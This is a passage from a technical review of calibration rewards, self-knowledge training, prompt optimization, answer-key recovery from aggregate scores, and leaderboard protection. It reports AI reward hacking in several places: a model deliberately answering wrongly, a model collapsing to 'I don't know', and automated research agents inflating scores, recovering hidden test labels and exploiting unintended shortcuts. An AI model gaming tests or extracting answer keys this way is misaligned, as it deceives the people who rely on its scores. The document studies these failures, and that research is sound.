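The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

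p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by answering correctly. An ordinary right-or-wrong verdict doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model had good reason to trust. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

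If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for a right answer, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, if the penalty counts double, an answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, even if the stated confidence is accurate. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the same problem with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this problem confidence reward hacking, shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and proves conditions that rule it out.

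### Training a model to know what it knows

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* measures how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones and uses evolution strategies to improve this ability.

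The model first answers a trivia question. In a separate conversation, it gets the same question with an instruction to reply only "Yes" if it knows the answer and is sure, and otherwise "No". The measure compares how often it replies "Yes" to questions that it answers correctly (the hit rate) and to questions that it gets wrong (the false alarm rate):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

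Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A model that replies "Yes" equally often when its answer is right and when it is wrong has a d′ of 0, however accurate its answers are. The paper treats a d′ of 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. d′ can't be calculated from a single response, because it requires both right and wrong answers and a separate judgement about each.

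Simple agreement between answers and judgements can be misleading. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement in the study, 90.7%, mostly because it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and replied "Yes" to 96.3%. Its d′ was only 0.68, lower than GPT 5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95.

The training score is simpler than d′. Each question earns one point for a correct answer and one for a judgement that matches the result, and the score of each altered copy of the model is its average over 256 questions. Training ran for 750 updates with 32 copies:

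| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.21 | 0.88 | 46.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

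In the published results, the 3B Qwen model replied "Yes" before training to about 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the rates were about 71% and 31%. By comparison, a method that trains for calibration cut the same model's calibration error from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised its d′ only to 0.41.

Both points in the score are necessary. With a point only for correct answers, the 1.5B model's d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. With a point only for matching judgements, the model learnt to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its judgements easy to get right but reduced its accuracy to almost zero. A smaller step size avoided this collapse, but accuracy still fell to 35.7%. The combined score removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because a correct answer with the wrong judgement scores the same as a wrong answer with the right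 one.

The paper argues that evolution strategies suit this goal because backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, can't pass through two separate conversations. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem because they need only a reward for each response, and that reward can depend on both conversations. GRPO, a policy gradient method, worked in the paper's own experiments, raising d′ to 0.70 on the 1.5B model and 0.87 on the 3B model. Evolution strategies did better on both models and took less than a quarter of GRPO's computing time on the 1.5B model, but the GRPO runs used groups of only four responses, so a better-tuned version might close some of the gap.

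A higher d′ could also come from cues in the questions, such as familiar names, without the model having any access to what it knows. To test this, the researchers taught the 1.5B model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This rules out familiarity from its original training, but the model may have recognised the questions it had just studied. The gains were much smaller on school science questions that require reasoning, where the 3B model's d′ rose from 0.25 to 0.39. A model may not be able to judge whether it can solve such a question until it has tried.

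## Language models that rewrite prompts and programs from feedback

A developer can also improve a system by rewriting the prompt or the program around the model, without changing the model's parameters. Automatic methods use a language model, here called the proposer, to do the rewriting. The proposer reads feedback on earlier versions and writes a new one. A separate program then tests the new version on a set of problems, and the cycle repeats.

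The proposer reads its feedback as text, so it can use error messages, correct answers and comments on what went wrong, which a policy gradient can't. The proposer can also misread this feedback, ignore it or copy it word for word into the new prompt.

### Past prompts with their scores

An early method of this kind, OPRO, relied mainly on aggregate scores. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposer the 20 best instructions so far, listed from worst to best, each with its accuracy on a small set of training problems. They also gave it three sample problems with their answers. At each step the proposer wrote eight new instructions, and a program scored them and updated the list.

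On GSM8K, OPRO used about 260 problems to compute each accuracy it gave as feedback. With the instruction "Let's solve the problem.", Google's PaLM 2-L answered 60.8% of the test problems correctly. The well-known human-written instruction "Let's think step by step." raised this to 71.8%. After 107 steps, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which reached 80.2%.

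The scores contributed to this result. When Yang and colleagues hid the accuracies, the new instructions got worse, even though the order of the list still showed which of the old ones were better. When the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once, with no chance to learn from their scores, none of them beat the starting instruction. The proposer also did much worse without the sample problems. Replacing the random samples with problems that earlier instructions had failed made little difference, apparently because the proposers of 2023 couldn't work out from the errors what to change.

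A separate experiment comes closer to testing learning from scores alone. The proposer had to find the slope and intercept of a line from its past guesses and a score for how well each fitted the data. GPT-4 needed 17 to 26 different guesses on average when the solution lay in the region where the search started, and about 100 or more when it lay far outside. The scores changed smoothly with the guess, so the proposer could keep changing its guesses in a direction that had improved the score.

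Prompts with similar meanings can score very differently. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. A list of scores gives the model proposing new prompts no explanation for a drop like this.

### Failures with comments, and results for each question

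GEPA gives the proposer much more to read. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. Choose one prompt from a pool of candidates.
2. Run it on a few training problems, usually three, and record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its outputs and the evaluator's comments.
3. Show this record to the proposer, which writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same problems, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
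5. Otherwise, test it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

Written feedback can include a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements that a response failed to meet. Evaluators often already produce this text, then reduce it to a score of 0.

In the first step, GEPA uses the results on individual validation questions instead of their average. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the validation set has four questions:

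| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

C is the only prompt that produces a correct answer to question 4, so it may contain an instruction that A lacks. B has twice C's average, but it produces no correct answers to questions that A gets wrong. A method that uses only the averages would still build on A and discard C first.

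GEPA lists the best prompts for each question: A and B for questions 1 and 2, A for question 3, and C for question 4. It then rules out B, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. Finally, it picks A or C at random to edit, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is among the best, so A has probability 3/4 and C has probability 1/4. GEPA couldn't make this choice from the averages alone, because if C's only right answer had been to question 1, its average would still be 0.25 but GEPA would have ruled it out.

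Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average score rose from 48.8 before optimization to 61.3 with the rule, but only to 54.9 when GEPA always edited the prompt with the best average. Because both versions gave the proposer the same kind of comments and ran the same kind of tests, the 6.4-point difference came from how they used the results, and it is a rare direct measurement of what is lost by averaging them.

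They also compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each task:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts in GEPA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
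| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks. GRPO led on AIME, by the equivalent of less than two of the 30 questions. GEPA gained most on the two tasks that involve searching for documents, where a prompt can describe a strategy. For HotpotQA, an optimized prompt instructed the model to use its second search to find what the first had missed, instead of rewording the question. GEPA used most of its attempts for validation, which only helps to select prompts, so the proposer learnt from at most a few hundred.

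The comparison shows that GEPA can learn from few attempts. It doesn't show that rewriting prompts beats training in the long run, because 24,000 attempts is a short run for GRPO, and the Countdown experiments described earlier used 3 million. GEPA also received comments, while GRPO received only numbers, so the methods differed in their feedback as well as in what they changed.

### What the proposer sees and which version it edits

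GEPA's proposer reads about failures and edits a version that already contains earlier improvements. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) separated these two factors in 1,750 runs on nine tasks.

One task was to send support tickets to the right queue. The original prompt was "Route the support ticket to a queue." and didn't name the six queues. The proposer had seven chances to improve it, and a program scored each new version on 16 tickets. In some runs the proposer always edited the original prompt. In others it edited the best version so far, which the paper calls parent inheritance. Separately, Yang and Shi varied what the proposer saw: nothing, four failures, four random examples that might include successes, or a model's summary that grouped all the failures into a few patterns. Each failure came with the input, the wrong output and the correct answer, so the proposer received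 more than a right-or-wrong verdict.

Across seven main tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the proposer, editing the best version so far added 0.238 to accuracy on new examples. The table gives four of the conditions, each averaged over ten runs per task:

| Task | Original prompt, no feedback | Original prompt, four failures | Original prompt, summary of all failures | Best version so far, four failures |
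|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming types of data | 0.279 | 0.408 | 0.683 | 0.917 |
| Rewriting dates | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Routing support tickets | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| Replying to customers | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.794 | 0.981 |
| Reasoning about negation | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| Program that reads durations | 0.633 | 0.562 | 0.637 | 0.963 |
| Program that reads file sizes | 0.738 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.929 |
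| Average | 0.515 | 0.633 | 0.789 | 0.946 |

(For the two program tasks, "original prompt" means the original program.)

Giving the proposer four raw failures with inheritance beat giving it a summary of all failures without inheritance by 0.157. Inheritance helps because each improved version keeps the rules the proposer has already found. The cases that version solves also drop off the list of failures, so the next four are new. On the five tasks with room to improve, a proposer with inheritance received 46% to 86% of the examples as failures over a run. Without inheritance, it received the same four failures every time, which were 17% to 25% of the examples.

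With inheritance, the summary helped only at the start. After two rounds it scored 0.173 higher than four raw failures on those five tasks, but by the fourth round this advantage was gone. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, saw something similar when they filled GEPA's small batches with examples of the current prompt's weaknesses. This improved the early candidates but didn't reliably improve the best final score. Replacing only one example in each batch worked better.

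A summary can also leave out information the proposer needs. In the first version of the customer-reply experiment, the instructions for writing summaries didn't ask for the correct answers, and 125 of 156 summaries left out the requirements for a good reply. With inheritance, accuracy was 0.519 using these summaries, compared with 0.981 using four raw failures. Accuracy rose to 0.869 when summaries had to include the requirements.

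Inheritance also helped with other models, adding 0.222 on five tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer didn't improve results on the three tasks that Yang and Shi tried, while inheritance still added 0.380 on those tasks. But the original prompts in most of the main tasks deliberately left out rules, which favours a method that collects rules one by one. On two public tests, one on banking questions and one on translation errors, inheritance added only 0.088 on average.

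Results on the banking test also depended heavily on the instructions to the proposer. The model had to sort customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. GEPA scored 0.664, and the simpler method of editing the best version after four failures scored 0.372. GEPA instructs the proposer to copy facts about the task into the new prompt. When Yang and Shi added one sentence with the same instruction to the simpler method, its score rose to 0.856, and it used less than half as many tokens as GEPA. Without inheritance, the method with the added sentence scored only 0.317, because the proposer saw the same four category names every time.

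On the five main tasks that involve prompts, the simpler method matched or beat GEPA on four and came within 0.01 of it on the fifth. Yet it always edits the version with the best average, a choice that lowered GEPA's score by 6.4 points in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues. The results are compatible because the methods also differ in how many failures they show the proposer and how they test new prompts. With seven revisions and a few dozen examples, a search may be too short to get stuck on one good prompt.

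### Scores alone compared with fuller feedback

None of the conditions in the 1,750 runs gave the proposer a score as its only information about the results. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. It optimized a model's harness, the surrounding program that decides what information to store, retrieve and put in the prompt. The proposer was Claude Code, a coding agent that could search files on all earlier versions of the harness. The task was to classify texts such as descriptions of symptoms and of legal cases, using examples that the harness had stored.

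| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy of its programs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier programs and their scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Programs, scores and summaries of what happened | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Programs, scores and full execution records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The execution records include the prompts, the model's outputs and the changes in what the harness stored. With these records, the median program was better than the best program from either of the other searches. Lee and colleagues also had the proposer write programs from the same starting point without learning from earlier attempts. The median of these programs scored 34.0% and the best scored 44.2%, so a history of programs and scores gave no clear advantage over independent attempts.

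Harnesses are hard to improve from scores alone, because a decision about what to store may cause an error many steps later. The accuracies in the table come from the examples used during the search, so the highest ones partly reflect luck. On separate test data, the program that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, still above the 40.9% of the best program designed by people. The richer feedback can include up to 10 million tokens of records from one evaluation, so a proposer needs tools to search them.

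On other tasks, a score alone produces results nearly as good as those from more detailed feedback. *Optimize_anything* (2026) presents a general tool for improving prompts, programs and other text, and compares using a single score with adding separate scores for different aspects of the task. On a task about analysing requests to a facilities team, the tool reached a validation score of 0.80 after 100 attempts with the separate scores, but needed about 600 with a single score. The final test scores were closer, at 86.3 with the separate scores and 82.5 without them. On a geometry problem about packing circles, the tool reached 94% of the best known result with only a score and matched that result when given extra information.

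The single number in that experiment combines different aspects of performance. This loses information in a different way from averaging verdicts on many responses, because it can happen even when scoring one response. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, studied the loss from combining qualities, using verifiers that make mistakes. Their agent searched for information and wrote a report with citations. Language models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim, and other checks covered the links, the numbering and the final answer. When judging support, the model agreed with a human on 80% of the citations in a small sample.

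GEPA rewrote the agent's prompts under several kinds of feedback. The reward on new topics rose by 0.075 when the feedback listed the result of each check and the judges' reasons for the weakest citations, but fell by 0.021 when the feedback was one combined number. Making the judges' scores coarser changed the gain only to 0.079, and averaging three rounds of judging changed it only to 0.059, so precision seems to matter less than knowing which check failed.

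The experiment had only two runs for each kind of feedback, and their results varied, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. With the combined score, one run found no improvement, and the other found a prompt that did better on the validation tasks but worse on new topics. The itemized feedback also included the judges' reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate scores alone would have helped.

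### The risk of copying answers

A proposer that reads correct answers can put them in the prompt. Lists of training questions with their answers made up nearly half of the words in the best prompts from the main experiment by Lumer and colleagues. The lists didn't help, since the new prompts improved the reward about as much on 500 tasks about new topics (0.079) as on the questions whose answers they might contain (0.090). When the researchers removed the answers and kept only the general rules, such as one claim per citation, the prompts still achieved more than half of the gain on a smaller test.

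In the banking test, by contrast, copying from the feedback more than doubled accuracy, because a category name applies to many future questions. The answer to one research question rarely helps with another. An aggregate score doesn't contain the answers, although a series of scores can reveal them, as the next section explains.

The prompts that Lumer and colleagues selected gained 0.202 on the validation tasks, more than twice their gain on new topics. Because the copied answers did not raise the score, Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to chance. GEPA chose the best of seven candidates using only 24 tasks, and the top scorer in a noisy comparison has usually had some luck. Such luck can inflate scores whatever the proposer reads, so a developer needs fresh questions to measure the real gain.

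### When a score is enough

The no-feedback results of Yang and Shi help to show when a proposer needs more than a score. They are easy to misread because the introduction lists an option in which the proposer sees "only the scalar score", while the no-feedback condition in the experiment hid the score as well. The proposer received only the original version and a description of the goal. A program still scored every proposal, but used the scores only to select the best one.

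On the date task, the original prompt, "Rewrite the date.", got 75% right, and the proposer's versions reached 100% without any feedback. The description of the goal mentioned the standard format, which the model already knew how to use. Feedback hardly changed the result on the negation task either. If the proposer can already write a good version, the score is needed only to select it.

For support tickets, accuracy stayed at zero because the proposer couldn't guess the names of the queues. Every proposal scored the same, so there was no basis for choosing between them. Showing the proposer these scores would hardly have helped. A score on 16 tickets carries at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits of information, so seven scores carry at most about 29 bits. If 10,000 names were equally plausible for each queue, finding all six would take about 80 bits. A single failed ticket shown with its correct answer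 would give the proposer one of the names in full.

A score can also be enough when the proposer doesn't already have the solution, if small changes to its proposal produce small, reliable differences in the score. Yang and colleagues' search for a line worked this way, though it was harder when the solution was further away. Packing circles is similar because the score is a precise measurement rather than an average of a few right-or-wrong answers.

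Extra feedback can lower accuracy when the proposer already has most of the information it needs. On the duration-reading task, showing the proposer four failures without inheritance lowered accuracy from 0.633 to 0.562. The proposer wrote programs for the formats in those four examples and left out others that it would have covered without them. In the translation test, where the original prompt already listed every possible answer, telling the proposer to copy facts from the feedback lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592. Yang and Shi therefore recommend including a run without feedback in every comparison. If that run does well, a score may be enough for the search.

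## What repeated aggregate scores reveal about single answers

Several aggregate scores on different selections of the answers can show which answers were right, even though one score alone doesn't. This weakens tests with a secret answer key, because each score the organiser reports reveals a little about the key.

### Weighing coins in groups

Mathematicians study this problem in terms of coins. Among N coins that look alike, some are false and weigh less than the genuine ones. Someone who knows both weights can weigh any group of coins and work out from the total how many are false. The task is to find all the false coins in as few weighings as possible. For a language model, the coins would be responses, the false coins would be wrong responses, and a weighing would be a count of the wrong responses in a chosen group.

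Weighing the coins one at a time takes N weighings. In 1963, Erdős and Rényi, in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, showed that three weighings are enough for four coins. Let x₁ be 1 if coin 1 is false and 0 if it is genuine, and likewise for the others. The three weighings give

- f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- f₂ = x₁ + x₃ + x₄
- f₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₄

and their sum is 3x₁ + 2(x₂ + x₃ + x₄). The second part is always even, so the sum is odd only if coin 1 is false. Suppose the results are 2, 1 and 2. They add up to 5, so coin 1 is false. Subtracting it from each result leaves one false coin among coins 2 and 3, none among coins 3 and 4, and one among coins 2 and 4. Coin 2 must be false, and coins 3 and 4 are genuine. The four coins have 16 possible patterns, and each produces a different set of three results.

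The saving grows with the number of coins. There are 2^N possible patterns, so finding the right one takes N bits of information. A weighing gives at most log₂(N + 1) bits, which means that any plan needs at least N/log₂(N + 1) weighings. For large N, most weighings give only about half that much, or ½ log₂ N bits, by the entropy formula in the first section. Dividing N by this amount gives

2N / log₂ N

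Erdős and Rényi proved that when N is large, no plan fixed in advance can succeed with noticeably fewer weighings than this. They also proved that about 3.17N/log₂ N weighings of randomly chosen groups are enough. Lindström, and independently Cantor and Mills, then found plans that reach the lower limit, according to the history in *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (Kim, 2012). Random groups also reach it if we accept a small chance of failure.

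For 1,000 coins the formula gives about 200 weighings, and for 10,000 coins about 1,500. It is an approximation for large N, and for four coins it gives four weighings when three are enough. The task takes fewer weighings when few coins are false. Bshouty's *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* gives a fast method that chooses each group based on earlier results and finds d false coins in about 2d log₂(N/d)/log₂ d weighings. For 50 false coins among 1,000, that is about 77 weighings.

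Erdős and Rényi also studied a version in which a player tries to guess a hidden sequence of zeros and ones and learns after each guess only how many digits match. Four guesses are enough to identify any sequence of five digits, and for long sequences of N digits the number needed again grows like 2N/log₂ N. A test with yes-or-no answers that reports only the number right has the same form. For 200 questions the formula gives about 52, so in principle a few dozen scores can be enough to work out the whole answer key.

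These results hold only if the totals are exact and the answers stay the same from one scoring to the next. Rounded or noisy scores reveal less. If a model writes new responses for each scoring, the verdicts change too, so the totals no longer describe a single set of verdicts.

### Learning from group totals

Sometimes a learner can't choose the groups. Apple's and Google's advertising systems, for example, protect users' privacy by reporting purchases only as totals, such as the number per campaign. An advertiser may still want to predict whether a particular person will buy something. Training a classifier for individual cases from group totals is called learning from label proportions. The learner gets every example in full, such as the details of each ad view, but only the share of positive labels in each group of k examples.

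The aim here is to find a rule that predicts labels, which is different from recovering each label in the training data. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, analyse how the cost depends on k. In their simplest case there are two candidate models, and one of them gives the true probability of a positive label for every example. Let β be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If both models predict the same overall share of positives, the number of examples needed to identify the correct one is proportional to

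k / β

They prove that this many examples are enough and that, apart from a constant factor, no method can succeed with fewer. (The proof that they are enough assumes that k is at least about 1/β.)

The number of groups is the number of examples divided by k, so it is proportional to 1/β whatever the group size. A total for 100 examples is therefore about as useful as the label of one example. The two models' predictions differ by a random amount on each example, so the squared difference between their predicted totals for a group is about kβ. The random variation in the actual total also grows in proportion to k, so larger groups don't make each total any more or less useful for telling the models apart.

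Policy gradients that use only a batch's average verdict have a similar cost, as an earlier section showed.

Grouping requires far fewer extra examples if the models predict different overall shares of positives. If these shares differ by Δ, about 1/Δ² examples are enough to tell the models apart for any group size, because adding up labels preserves the overall share.

To train a classifier in practice, Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a penalty that they can calculate from totals. Let T be the number of positives in a group, M the sum of the model's predicted probabilities for that group, p the overall share of positives, and q the model's average prediction over all examples. The penalty is

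(1/k)[(T − kp) − (M − kq)]² + (q − p)²

The first term measures how well the model predicts which groups have unusually many or few positives, and the second measures how accurate its overall average is. The expected penalty equals the model's average squared error on single examples, because the variances of independent errors add. Training on totals therefore has the same goal as training on individual labels.

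Earlier guarantees for comparable methods required the number of examples to grow with k² or k³. In a test with artificial data, the variance of the new penalty stayed near 0.034 as groups grew from 2 to 128 examples, and reached 0.055 at 256. The variance of two earlier methods grew in proportion to the group size. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also trained classifiers on four datasets, including one of photographs of either animals or machines, with groups of 1 to 512 examples. The new penalty gave the highest accuracy at every group size, and its lead was largest for big groups and short training.

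The theory assumes that examples are grouped at random. Real groups, such as the people who saw one campaign, may differ systematically, so the results may not carry over exactly. The number of training groups needed also depends on the goal. If the aim is only to predict the share of positives in new groups, that number grows at most logarithmically with group size, according to *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014).

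### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Scores can also mislead a developer who isn't trying to learn about individual answers. Suppose a model would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of questions. Its score on 200 random questions has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. If a developer scores 20 such models independently and reports the best result, that result will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high, or about 76% instead of 70%.

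The table gives the expected excess of the best score, in percentage points:

| Number of scorings | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 3.3 |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the excess by about two thirds, while scoring 100 candidates instead of 1,000 reduces it by less than a quarter.

The calculation assumes that all the models are equally good and that the chance errors in their scores are independent. If the models answer the same questions and make similar mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, and the top score is less inflated. If some models are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Picking the top scorer is still reasonable, but its score is a poor estimate of its quality.

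A general limit applies when all the models exist before anyone sees a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use the standard result that, for k models and n questions, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k e^(−2ε²n)

Because k appears outside the exponent, a developer can score many models on the same test. Keeping this limit at 5% for 1,000 models instead of 20 takes only about 60% more questions.

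The limit no longer holds once the developer designs new models in response to earlier scores. A change may raise the score only because it suits those particular questions, and the next model keeps that change. If the scores are exact and a participant sets out to exploit them, the error can grow in proportion to √k, far faster than the logarithmic growth for models fixed in advance.

### Reporting only clear improvements

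Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for competitions like those on Kaggle, where teams submit predicted labels for a test set and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organiser chooses a margin η. If a new submission's score is higher than the one already shown by more than η, the mechanism shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

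For example, with 1,000 questions and η = 0.02, a team might see the following:

| Submission | Right answers | Right answers it had to exceed | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 701 | – | 0.70 |
| 2 | 713 | 720 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 684 | 720 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 727 | 720 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 735 | 740 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 743 | 740 | 0.74 |

The team can't tell that its second submission was better than its third. It learns only that neither was clearly better than the first, so it can't build on small differences that may be due to chance.

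The proof that this works counts the information in the feedback. The score shown can rise at most about 1/η times, and nothing changes between rises. To describe a whole history of t submissions, it is enough to list when each rise happened and what the new score was. This takes at most

B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η)

bits. For 1,000 submissions and η = 0.02, B is about 916 bits, whereas 1,000 exact scores on 1,000 questions could take up to 10,000 bits. Since a team's next submission depends on the feedback so far, B bits of feedback can lead to at most 2^B different models. The limit for models fixed in advance then covers all of them at once, with 2^B in place of k.

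The choice of η involves a trade-off. A small margin allows more rises and so reveals more about the test, which adds an error of roughly √(1/(ηn)), leaving out logarithms. A large margin makes the score shown less precise, which adds an error of up to η. The two are about equal when η is close to n^(−1/3), and with a margin of this kind, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is very likely to be at most a constant times

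(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The error here is the largest gap during the competition between the score shown and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The number of submissions enters the error bound only through a logarithm, even when each submission depends on all earlier feedback. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log k/n), so the Ladder may not be the best possible method.

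The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 questions, the expression is 0.24 even without the constant, so it hardly limits the error. With a million questions, it is about 0.03. Halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for a single ordinary score.

A practical version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the submissions themselves. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each question, and shows the new score if the improvement is larger than the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. Similar submissions therefore need only a small improvement. For example, if two submissions get different results on 40 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 0.006, or six questions. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, and their proof doesn't cover it.

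They applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few submissions in the top ten moving by one or two places. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when scores are already reliable, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder prevents cheating. In a separate simulation with a participant who tried to inflate the score, ordinary scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

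A team with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback, because each account has its own history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which avoids the problem.

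The Ladder protects a score by withholding information that could help improve a model. In the prompt-rewriting experiments described earlier, a proposer could build on small differences between prompts, but the Ladder would hide most of those differences. Developers who want detailed feedback can use one set of questions to guide the search and keep another to measure the result.

### Automated researchers that saw one score

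*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study from Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested how far nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could get on a research problem when the only test result they received was an aggregate score. The problem was how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

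The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

"Accuracy with correct labels" is the student's accuracy after training on the true answers. If the teacher scored 60% and this accuracy were 80%, a student that scored 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

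Each agent worked in its own computing environment, and the researchers had removed all the correct labels from the training and test data there. It could design methods, train models and submit predictions to a separate server, which returned only the PGR. The agents could submit as often as they liked. They shared findings and code with each other, and each started with a different, deliberately vague research direction.

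Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. When the agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

Besides the score, the agents could use training logs, the student's predictions and small experiments to guide their work before submitting anything. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues compared this approach with an evolutionary search that chose and altered ideas by their PGR alone, and concluded that the agents' approach was more promising. If a method failed because of a poor training setting, the search might abandon the whole idea, whereas an agent could find the fault in the logs and fix it. Their conclusion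 agrees with the prompt-rewriting experiments, in which access to full execution records helped much more than a history of scores.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used evolution strategies as its last step. Without using correct labels, this step scored altered copies of the student on whether their judgements were confident and stayed consistent when the two replies swapped places.

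### Whether the improvement was real

With unlimited submissions, agents used test scores to guide the search as well as to measure its result, so some of the gain in PGR could have come from luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered some of the hidden test labels. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

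A high score could also come from an unintended solution. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and had the student choose it without using the teacher. On a programming task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified such entries and used only the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

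Tests on new data give a better measure of what the agents found. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, and allowed changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
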